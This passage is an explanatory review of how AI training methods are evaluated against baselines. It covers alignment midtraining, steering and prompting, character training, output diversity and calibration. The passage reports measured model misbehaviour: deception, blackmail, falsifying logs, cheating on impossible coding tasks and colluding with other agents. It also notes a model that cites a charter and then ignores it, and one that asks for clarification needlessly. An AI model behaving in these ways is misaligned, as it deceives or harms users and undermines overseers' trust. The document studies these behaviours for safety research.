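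Harmful fine-tuning removed the protection. The team trained the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining variants was consistently more resistant.

The documents also had narrow effects. On a personality test, the base models differed little in traits such as openness and agreeableness. The alignment model scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered one, but post-training removed most of the differences in such traits. The team also tried 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction with friendly AI characters added, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. These stories reduced misaligned answers much less than the targeted documents did. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked better mainly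 because they resemble the test questions.

### OpenAI's test with both kinds of documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents with a more capable model and more realistic tasks. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one version on about 340 million tokens of alignment documents, a second on about as many tokens of misalignment documents, and left out this stage for a third.

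All three then had the same reasoning training, with SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and question answering. It included no safety training, because that could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The finished models scored similarly on hard science questions and competitive programming, so a general difference in capability is unlikely to explain differences in their behaviour.

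The three models ranked as expected on the 4,174 questions, with the one trained on alignment documents doing best and the one trained on misalignment documents doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The order did not hold on seven chat tests, which included tests of deception in real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and blackmail. The model trained on alignment documents and the one trained on misalignment documents had similar scores on five of the tests. The alignment documents led to better behaviour on the blackmail test, and the misalignment documents led to better behaviour on a test of concern for human well-being. Both models scored at least as well as the model trained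 on neither on all seven tests.

On agentic tests, where a model carries out a task in several steps, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. These tests included checks for secretly breaking rules and for cheating on impossible programming problems. The model trained on alignment documents scored best on not falsifying logs and not colluding with other agents, but worst on honestly checking a long document. With this many tests, some differences like these would occur by chance.

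### What the misalignment documents control for

The chat results look like a success for alignment midtraining only if the model trained on misalignment documents is left out. Suppose a model behaves well in 70% of chats with no added documents, 78% with alignment documents, and 77% with misalignment documents. Comparing only the first two would suggest that the good examples caused the 8-point gain. But the bad examples produced a 7-point gain, so most of the improvement must come from something that both sets of documents share.

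OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment make the subject more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more readily in reinforcement learning. Both sets of documents also discuss the action that the AI decided against, and both come from safety-trained language models. OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents make a model better at noticing tests. The third model skipped a training stage, so it was trained on 340 million fewer tokens. A fourth model, trained on the same amount of text about an unrelated subject, would separate the effect of the subject from the effect of more training.

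The same comparison is possible with the data from Tice and colleagues. Let U, A and M be the rates of misaligned answers for the unfiltered, alignment and misalignment models. If good and bad examples push equally hard in opposite directions, then:

- Shared effect (a fall due to what both sets of documents have in common) = U − (A + M) / 2
- Content effect (a fall due to good examples, or a rise due to bad ones) = (M − A) / 2

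For the main base models, (9.2 + 50.8) / 2 is 30.0, so the shared effect is 44.7 − 30.0 = 14.7 points. The content effect is (50.8 − 9.2) / 2 = 20.8 points. Using the "AI assistant" prompt after post-training, the article questions give:

| Documents added | Shared effect, base | Shared effect, post-trained | Content effect, base | Content effect, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 14.7 | 21.4 | 20.8 | 7.2 |
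| Midtraining | 8.1 | 7.5 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| After midtraining | 7.5 | 10.1 | 36.3 | 16.6 |

Post-training cut the content effect by more than half in every row, while the shared effect stayed about the same or grew. For documents added throughout pretraining, the shared effect ended up three times as large as the content effect. This agrees with OpenAI's chat results, in which documents of either kind helped. For documents added late, the content effect was still larger than the shared effect.

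The calculation is rough because good and bad examples may not have equally strong effects, and because all three rows use the same unfiltered model. Any peculiarity of that model, such as its tendency to favour one position, would appear as a shared effect in every row.

### How far the two studies disagree

On the questions both teams used, OpenAI's results agree in direction with the earlier ones. The teams disagree about how far the effect extends, and Tice and colleagues had not measured chat or agentic behaviour. They describe their two-option questions as simplistic and note that their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

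Several differences could explain why OpenAI found a smaller effect. The larger model already chose well on most questions, which left less room for improvement. It also reasoned before answering, while the smaller base models gave a letter immediately. Reasoning may let a model reconsider an answer that only resembles its training documents. The synthetic text was also a smaller share of the larger model's total training, and was added all at once without ordinary text mixed in. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few and that adding the documents earlier might have a more lasting effect.

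The studies also differed in post-training. The smaller models had SFT and DPO with some safety data but no reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's models had reinforcement learning but no safety data. Neither study shows what alignment documents would add to a frontier model trained with both. The agentic results are still a serious problem for anyone hoping to prevent scheming this way, because an AI would have the most opportunity to deceive or sabotage when working autonomously.

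### Later tests with matched controls

Other teams have since tested different kinds of documents at this stage. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that identical fine-tuning can lead to different values, depending on which description of its intended behaviour the model was trained on first. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) says the evidence is mixed on whether such effects last. Unlike OpenAI's study, it includes a control with the same amount of text on unrelated subjects.

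In one experiment, an AI in an invented world assigns crews to trading ships. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both principles lead to the same choice. In new cases where the principles conflict, a model of about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the others. The documents therefore determined which principle the model learned from the ambiguous examples.

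Changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter undid this. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, however, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, so questions about its principles alone would not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also gave some models examples whose answers were determined by the charter alone. These examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. The control learned those five clauses as well as the model with charter documents did, so the documents had no measurable effect on them. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. Without the control, compliance with the first five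 clauses would also have seemed to come from the documents.

The effect shrank again when reinforcement learning replaced SFT. For a third model that answered without reasoning, Baines and colleagues report an advantage over the control of 34% after SFT and 8% after reinforcement learning, presumably in percentage points. The control was less closely matched in this experiment, with 50 million tokens of midtraining compared with 190 million for the charter version. Most of the study's results also come from a single run per condition.

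Tice and Korbak, who were each first author on one of the two earlier studies, also contributed to *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents that confine unsafe behaviour to a special context, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, using a system prompt that placed it in that context, and tested it without the prompt.

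The control model had the same fine-tuning and system prompt but was not trained on the documents. It gave harmful advice 49% of the time, compared with 21% for the model trained on a mixture of the documents. On six broader tests, their average misalignment rates were 41% and 17%, respectively. The control did no better than a model fine-tuned without the prompt, so the prompt helped only because the documents had given its words a meaning.

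The method did not work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. A simpler alternative uses no special documents and instead openly asks for harmful advice in the system prompt during fine-tuning. This led to less harmful advice in later tests than the documents did, and about as little misalignment in broader tests.

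## Trained traits against the same request in a prompt

The experiments with alignment documents compare models that were trained differently. Someone who already has a finished instruct model can instead ask for the behaviour in the system prompt, which requires no further training.

Suppose an instruct model brings up animal welfare in 20% of the conversations where it matters, and a team raises the rate to 70% after a month of generating data, training the model and checking for side effects. If adding a sentence to the original model's system prompt raises the rate to 66%, training improves on prompting by only 4 percentage points. Comparing the trained model only with the unprompted one would show a 50-point gain and make training look like the only way to get the behaviour.

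A suitable prompt often exists already, because researchers who want to train a trait into a model usually write a description of it and have a language model generate training data from that description. Comparing the trained model with a model given the same description in its prompt shows what training added beyond the description. The prompt also adds input to every conversation, so a 270-token description adds 270 million tokens over a million conversations, while most of the work of training is done once.

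### AxBench

Steering edits a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token between input and output. Researchers like it because they can see which direction in the activations they changed. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of steering with fine-tuning and prompting on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter instruct versions of Gemma-2.

The model has to answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. There are 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. A language model rates every response 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept (c), its relevance to the request (r) and its fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

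score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by filling the response with mentions of bridges and ignoring the request.

For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, which went before the request. For fine-tuning, the team used 72 example responses that contained the concept. The simplest steering method, difference in means, also uses responses without the concept:

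w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

new activation = old activation + α × w

The number α sets the strength. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that find directions without labelled examples. They learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few items in a large dictionary of features, and a language model then labels each feature with a concept. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to produce it.

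Averaging over the two layers gives these scores:

| Method | Kind | 2 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning of activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full SFT | Fine-tuning of all weights | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning of small added matrices | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Steering | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Steering | 0.24 | 0.24 |
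| SAE | Steering | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On the small model, prompting and the best fine-tuning method are tied. On the larger one, prompting leads by 0.30, because its score rises by half while the other methods' scores hardly change. In 2021, Askell and colleagues found that prompts worked better on larger base models, and the pattern seems to hold for instruct models too. Full SFT has no score for the larger model and covers only 20 concepts, so its overall average of 0.68 isn't directly comparable to prompting's 0.89.

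The prompt also had less tuning, because Wu and colleagues used only one prompt and made one attempt with it. For each steering method and concept, they tried 14 strengths on half of the ten requests and scored the best strength on the other half.

How strong ReFT-r1 looks depends on what it is compared with. It beats SAEs in 82% of comparisons and has more than three times their average score, but its average is only 61% of prompting's. The unmodified instruct model would be an even weaker reference than SAEs, since it rarely has a reason to mention the Golden Gate Bridge and would presumably score close to zero.

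However, the task suits prompting. A model that follows instructions can easily mention a bridge, but it may not easily stay honest under pressure. Responses were at most 128 tokens long, and no user tried to persuade the model to drop the concept.

### An attempt to catch up

Wu and colleagues suspected that the SAEs scored low partly because of poor labels. The automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, so a feature may do something useful that its label doesn't cover.

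In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this with better labels. They ran the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for SAE features that were active in posts with a given tag and mostly inactive in others, and used the tag as the feature's label. They then steered with the best-matching features, choosing a strength for each.

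On several forums, the relabelled features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores had also risen, perhaps because the new labels are simpler and easier for the model to follow.

That rise makes the comparison with LoRA less convincing, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark and didn't retrain LoRA on the new concepts. If easier concepts helped prompting, they might have helped LoRA too. The comparison between steering and prompting doesn't have this problem, because both methods used the same labels and the same 20 requests. The gap between them mostly closed on the rating for the concept alone, so much of steering's remaining disadvantage is in relevance and fluency.

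Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the prompt baseline can seem unfair, since developers trained the model to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to someone choosing how to control a model, because the instruction training has already happened and a new method has to improve on what it makes possible. It matters more if the aim is to find out what a feature represents, because steering is then an experiment on the model's internals, which a prompt can't replace. Jørgensen and Hansen accept much of this, and describe steering as controlled damage to the model, less useful in a product than in research.

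### Characters in the weights and in the prompt

AxBench covers topics, whereas Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared the same three approaches on personality in *Open Character Training*. They gave three small instruct models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and secretly malicious ones.

Each character starts as a "constitution" of about ten first-person sentences. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers requests with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same requests without it. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. This is close to context distillation, except that the teacher is a different model and the student also learns from rejected answers.

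In a second stage, the small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The team then fine-tunes the model on these texts, hoping to fill in details the constitution leaves out.

One reference is the original small model with the full constitution in its system prompt, a comparison that many such studies lack. The others are a steered model and a model that had only the first stage of training.

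Maiya and colleagues tested how easily each model drops its character by adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 requests. One instruction reads "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." Another asks for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A classifier trained on each method's ordinary answers then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each response. High accuracy meant that the model had kept its character despite the added instruction.

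The prompted characters often reverted to answering like a standard assistant. Steering was much more robust than prompting in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training gave the best results on average, and its second stage improved on the first.

This is evidence that a trained character can outlast a prompted one, but the prompt could have been stronger. It contains a description of the character's traits and an instruction not to reveal them, with no instruction for when a user asks for a neutral style. Adding a sentence such as "Keep this manner even if someone asks you to drop it" might have closed some of the gap, and would have been easy to test.

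Giving way also isn't obviously a failure. An assistant trained to be sarcastic should probably stop when a user asks it to, whereas a trait like honesty is meant to withstand such requests. The classifier's score averages over all 11 characters, so it combines cases where persistence is desirable with cases where it's a nuisance.

A further test looks at the effect of earlier conversation. The original model answers a request in its normal voice, the user types "Tell me more", and a trained model takes over. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect identification, was as follows:

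| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly helps a model recover its character after a response that lacks it. This comparison doesn't include a prompted model, so it can't show whether a constitution in the system prompt would work as well.

Maiya and colleagues also had a language model choose the more coherent of two responses in character. The fully trained model won these shares of the comparisons:

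| Opponent | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steered model | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

For Gemma, the standard error against the prompted model is 6.2 points, so the result is compatible with no difference. The team had the impression that Gemma played its prompted characters more realistically than the other two models. On Llama and Qwen, the advantage is large, but the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the preferred answers for the first stage of training and may have favoured responses that resembled its own. The team also discarded comparisons in which the judge's verdict depended on the order of the responses. Counting those as ties would move the win rates towards 50%.

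To measure preferences more broadly, the researchers let each model choose between pairs drawn from about 150 traits and ranked the traits by Elo rating. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. That is a large increase over the untrained models, but giving all three the same constitution in a prompt might also have made their choices more alike.

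### Compassion for animals

In another experiment, researchers tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B concern for animals by training it on about 2,700 synthetic memos, abstracts and reports. The documents associate concern for animals with good results but contain no instructions to care about them. The model scored 76.8% on a new benchmark of 26 questions about animal harm, compared with 40.4% when it was instead instruction-tuned on example answers.

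The 36-point gap appears to favor documents strongly, especially since the benchmark uses the same question-and-answer format as the instruction data, but part of the gap may come from more training on the subject. The two methods had the same purpose, but the documents contained 5.12 million tokens related to compassion and the instruction data 0.19 million, 27 times fewer. The researchers acknowledge this difference, as well as differences in content.

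The comparison leaves out the starting model's score. If that score was 40%, instruction tuning did not change it. If it was 20%, instruction tuning doubled it and the documents nearly quadrupled it. The comparison also lacks an instruct model with a sentence in its prompt asking it to take animals' interests into account. Running 26 questions through such a model would take much less work than generating thousands of documents.

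The gap didn't last through further fine-tuning on ordinary data:

| Further training examples | Documents | Instruction tuning | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The researchers report a p-value of 0.001 for the gap after 2,500 examples and no significant difference after 5,000. On a 26-question benchmark, 6.2 points amounts to fewer than two questions, so the small p-value probably reflects repeated answers to the same few questions. The benchmark has since grown to 115 questions.

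The gap closed because the document-trained model's score fell while the other model gained 11 points from fine-tuning that was not meant to teach compassion. Since unrelated training can change the score this much, every stage needs a reference, including a model that gets only the further fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, that model might also score 52%, which would mean that neither method had a lasting effect on the score.

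The researchers used a better control for a related claim. They trained another model on documents about urban density and asked both models about compassion for people, which the animal documents never mention. The animal-welfare model scored 11 points higher. Training on synthetic documents in general can't easily explain that difference, although this control doesn't test a prompt either.

### Values from a written specification

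Li and colleagues used model spec midtraining to give models different values with identical fine-tuning. Before the usual fine-tuning on chats, a model trains on documents that discuss a model spec, a developer's written description of how a model should behave. Teaching a model the reasons for a behaviour can also help the behaviour carry over to new situations.

The reference model for the difference in values had the same fine-tuning but was trained on different documents beforehand. This isolates the effect of the documents, but only a comparison with a model given the spec in its prompt would show whether a developer needs them.

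Some specs are short enough to fit conveniently in a prompt. The shipping charter that Baines and colleagues used in their tests of alignment midtraining is about 200 words long. An instruct model given the charter before each decision would be a natural addition to their comparisons. Its prompt would contain all seven clauses, including the two that the midtrained models followed only some of the time.

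A model can read or remember a rule and still not follow it. Baines and colleagues examined the written reasoning of a model midtrained on the charter. The model often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned in midtraining, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. A prompted model could do the same, so its choices would need the same test.

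The interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted Li and colleagues' method to a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. They started from a short list of desirable traits. For midtraining, they generated forum threads, emails and papers about a Gemini that has those traits. For SFT, they put the relevant traits in Gemini 3.1 Pro's system prompt and had it answer difficult requests for advice and refine its answers. They then removed the system prompt and trained Flash on the results.

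Their reference is Flash trained on the same ordinary SFT data but no synthetic data. Adding the synthetic chats brought mild to significant improvements over this reference on all of the team's safety tests. Midtraining helped on most of them, often on top of the gain from SFT. Capabilities stayed roughly the same. The reference had no other post-training, so these gains don't show what the method would add to the version of Flash that people use.

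A prompted reference would be especially informative here because a prompted model wrote the training answers. If Flash with the list of traits in its system prompt behaved as well as the trained Flash, the training would mainly have removed the need for the prompt. The training could also have done more, because Pro is a stronger model and its revised answers may be better than anything Flash would write from the list alone.

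As in the charter experiments, a model could know the traits without acting on them. Models could name the traits far better after midtraining than after SFT, but the early midtrained models didn't reliably show them in conversation.

Training also produced unintended habits. An early attempt to teach the model to clarify vague requests led it to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?". Each training example was sensible, but together they taught the model to ask every time. A clumsy prompt might have the same effect, but a developer can rewrite a prompt in a minute.

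Some apparent improvements can come from lost abilities. The synthetic chats contained no tool calls, and training on them sometimes made the model worse at using tools unless the team mixed in ordinary data. In a test of whether a model breaks rules to reach a goal, a model that can't operate its tools may appear to be refusing. A prompted Flash would have kept its ability to use tools, so comparing the two models' tool use on harmless tasks would help reveal the loss.

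### Robustness as a separate outcome

Even when a prompt works as well as training on average, a developer can have good reasons to train. The prompt may be absent, for instance when another company builds a product on the model and writes its own prompt. A user may override it, as in the character experiment. Its influence may also fade in a long conversation, when thousands of words follow its few sentences. Two methods with equal averages in ordinary use could still differ greatly in these situations.

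How much the first reason matters depends on who controls the prompt. A company that runs its own chatbot can insert the prompt every time. If the weights are open, anyone can leave the prompt out, but they can also fine-tune the model. Tice and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning removed the benefit of their alignment documents.

Further training can weaken a trained trait. In the animal experiment, 5,000 ordinary examples erased the documents' advantage. Baines and colleagues saw something similar when they midtrained models on documents about an invented version of Python, then fine-tuned them on examples of four of its rules. Models of every size then followed four other rules less often than before. A prompt, by contrast, is easy to restore after an update, and it also works on the next model, though perhaps not equally well.

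The case for training therefore depends on measurements under pressure, and both methods have to take the same test. Suppose the share of responses with the desired behaviour is:

| Method | Ordinary use | User asks the model to stop | After 40 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 82% | 45% | 70% |
| Training | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| Training and prompt | 85% | 76% | 80% |

These invented figures would justify training the trait to make it more resistant to users, but not to make it last through long conversations. They would also show that training and prompting work best together, which isn't guaranteed, because some distilled models do worse when given their original prompt again.

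An overall average would hide nearly all of this difference. If users ask the model to stop in 2% of conversations and the rest are ordinary, the prompted model averages 81.3% and the trained one 81.8%. For a trait that prevents serious harm, that 2% of conversations may be what matters.

Baines and colleagues also varied the pressure on the models by changing how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. Models with consistent fine-tuning kept choosing the charter's crew as the extra cost grew. Models fine-tuned with 2% conflicting examples chose it far less often as the extra cost grew. Testing at a single price would have missed how quickly that rate fell.

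Attempts to undo a trait also work better when they adapt to the model. Google DeepMind had a second model try to provoke a violation of a given trait over five turns, deciding before each turn whether to escalate, ease off or change its approach. Some failures, such as changing one's mind because a user pushes back, can't occur in a single turn. Applying the same procedure to a prompted Flash would directly test whether training makes traits more robust than prompting does.

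The studies differ in how much of this they measured:

| Study | Reference used | Reported gain | Reference left out of that comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, ReFT-r1 | SAE steering and a prompted instruct model | 0.38 above SAEs, 0.35 below prompting | Prompted model under pressure to drop the concept |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | LoRA's earlier score and a prompted instruct model | Close to LoRA, below prompting | LoRA trained on the new concepts |
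| Maiya and colleagues, request to drop the role | Prompted and steered models | Character survives more often on average | Prompt that tells the model to resist |
| Maiya and colleagues, follow-up answer | First stage of training only | 0.11 to 0.20 in F1 | Prompted model |
| Animal compassion | Instruction tuning with far fewer tokens on the subject | 36 points, falling to 0.5 after further fine-tuning | Starting model, with and without a prompt |
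| Model spec midtraining | Same fine-tuning after different documents | Different values from identical fine-tuning | Instruct model with the spec in its prompt |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Flash | Same SFT data without synthetic chats | Mild to significant on all safety tests | Flash with the list of traits in its prompt |

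## Side effects measured against the base model

When a developer tests a new method by comparing the treated model with an instruct model, the comparison misses any fault the two models share. Suppose a base model writes 20 bedtime stories about 20 different heroes, while the instruct model and the treated model both keep writing about the same three. This comparison shows no loss of variety, although post-training has removed most of it.

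Askell and colleagues used a base model as the reference when they looked for lost capabilities. Diversity, calibration and political stance also change between a base model and its instruct version. Any of these changes may be damage or may be what the developers wanted.

### Two kinds of diversity

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, call variety between a model's responses distributional pluralism and variety within a single response Overton pluralism. Suppose someone asks a model five times whether the gender wage gap is a myth. If it answers yes three times and no twice, it shows distributional pluralism. If every response sets out both views, it shows Overton pluralism, even though the responses resemble one another.

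To measure variety between responses, researchers sample several responses to the same prompt and compare every pair. The simplest comparison counts shared words:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of word stems in the two responses. Other measures compare meaning. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and the average distance between the lists is the semantic diversity. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses, so 16 identical responses score 1 and 16 unrelated ones score 16.

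Post-training can make a model's responses more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. On story prompts, the diversity of wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

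### Errors removed and answers merged

Lake and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended questions, with five responses to each. They compared the bare base model, the base model with the URIAL prompt, and the official chat model:

| Model | Contested: overlap | Contested: words | Open-ended: overlap | Open-ended: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
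| Base | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Base with URIAL | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |

Responses from the trained model overlapped twice as much as the bare base model's on the contested questions and three times as much on the open-ended ones. But the URIAL prompt alone produced 32% of the rise on the contested questions and 57% on the open-ended ones, so using the bare base model as the reference overstates how much training reduced diversity. Longer responses may also overlap more because they contain a larger number of common words.

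To check whether useful information had disappeared, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base response was and how fully the chat response covered it. When the chat model left out content from a base response, that response tended to be unhelpful. For example, when asked which medicine to take for a cold, the base model once produced a fragment of structured data listing doses. One long answer from the chat model included much of the useful advice found in the other base responses.

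The chat model also merged answers on contested questions. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides, so its responses differed less from one another but each contained more variety. Lake and colleagues conclude that better quality and merged answers explain most of the apparent loss of variety. They tested only question answering and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

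They also tried to make a base model reproduce the chat model's answers. The closest imitation came from a prompt containing three of the chat model's answers to other questions and a summary of its answer to the test question. On open-ended questions, the best of five base responses had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, compared with an average of 0.34 between two of the chat model's own answers. On contested questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

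This test favors the base model, because it compares the best of five attempts with an average and because the summary gives it the content of the answer. The result shows only that a base model can write an aligned model's answer from an outline, not that it would have produced the same content without one.

### Variety lost among good answers

Removing errors and merging answers can't easily explain a loss of variety in fiction, where there is no correct answer and a story can't have ten alternative heroes. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as the hero's name, the location and the genre. The diversity of an attribute is its entropy:

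H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of stories with label i. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if every story takes place in a forest, and 2 if four locations are equally common.

Story diversity rose with model size in base models but fell in instruct models. A test on small models would therefore underestimate the loss at larger sizes. The team also asked the instruct models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one response. Asking for several stories helped most, but it didn't close the gap to the base models. Part of that gap may reflect quality, since many base-model outputs are poor or off topic.

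Springer and colleagues then trained their own models and found that more SFT examples reduced diversity further. They also added topic and content labels to the pretraining documents. Post-training included these labels in the input but did not train the model to predict them, so the model kept its earlier tendency to choose varied labels. This closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity for a 2.5-billion-parameter model, so a model can learn to follow instructions without losing this much variety.

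For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity twice, once among all 16 responses and once among the correct ones. If a loss disappears when only correct answers count, the model has mostly stopped making varied mistakes. Their scores for the base and final Instruct models give:

| Test | Fall among all answers | Fall among correct answers | Share of the fall that remains |
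|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% |

Nearly all the lost variety was among wrong programs on HumanEval, as Lake and colleagues' account would predict, but among correct answers on IFEval. Karouzos and colleagues give the remaining share for MBPP as 38% in their summary, which is hard to reconcile with their scores and may instead be the share due to errors. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because diversity among correct answers can only be measured on problems with at least two correct answers. A weak base model is therefore scored on fewer, and probably easier, problems than its trained version.

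The reference point also affects which training stage gets the blame. Averaged over 15 tasks, the share of the base model's semantic diversity that remained after each stage was:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and raised that to 62%. Measured from the base model, the same stage appears to have removed 38% of the diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think data narrowed the model's answers because it came from only two teacher models, while the Instruct data came from more sources. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left 93% of the diversity, so post-training doesn't always cause a large loss.

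All these figures were measured at a temperature of 0.6. At the base model's recommended settings, with a temperature of 1.0, its semantic diversity was 14% higher on average and 48% higher on MBPP. Using those settings for the base model alone would lower the final Instruct model's share of the base model's average diversity from 34% to about 30%. The collapse is too large to be an effect of temperature, but temperature might explain a smaller loss.

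Getting closer to the base model's diversity can also make a model worse. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think model from reasoning before it answered, the semantic diversity of its summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, near the base model's 0.353, but the share that a judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 13%. They conclude that suppressing reasoning doesn't restore diversity. These scores are an exception, though much of the added diversity probably came from bad summaries.

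For creative work, the base model is a better standard for variety than for quality. On story prompts, a judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models to the base model in over 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge who sees one story from each model can't tell that the next 15 will be similar. Post-training therefore helps someone who wants a single story, but may not help a writer looking for 16 ideas.

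### Calibration

A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy. Among the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. Researchers can read the implied confidence from the probability of the answer's token, or ask the model to state its confidence. They usually group answers by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

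where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model is always 80% confident but right only 60% of the time, its error is 20 points.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contains the best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as showing that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

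More recent models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They ran the instruct models with and without the chat template, which separates the effect of the layout from that of the weights. The averages were:

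| Model | Accuracy | Error in implied confidence | Error in stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 6.2 points | 39.3 points |
| Instruct, no template | 71.8% | 19.3 points | 54.8 points |
| Instruct with template | 72.9% | 22.0 points | 60.8 points |

The average implied-confidence error rose from 6.2 to 22.0, more than three and a half times its original size. The paper describes this rise as 15.8%, but 15.8 is the difference in points. The new weights account for 13.1 of those points and the template for the rest. The increase varied widely between models. The error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the largest Llama model, and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smallest Gemma.

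The training objective may explain part of the damage. If an answer is right 70% of the time, next-token prediction loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 70%. DPO instead rewards widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses, so the model has no such reason to stop at 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B and finds that the DPO version is significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions are better calibrated.

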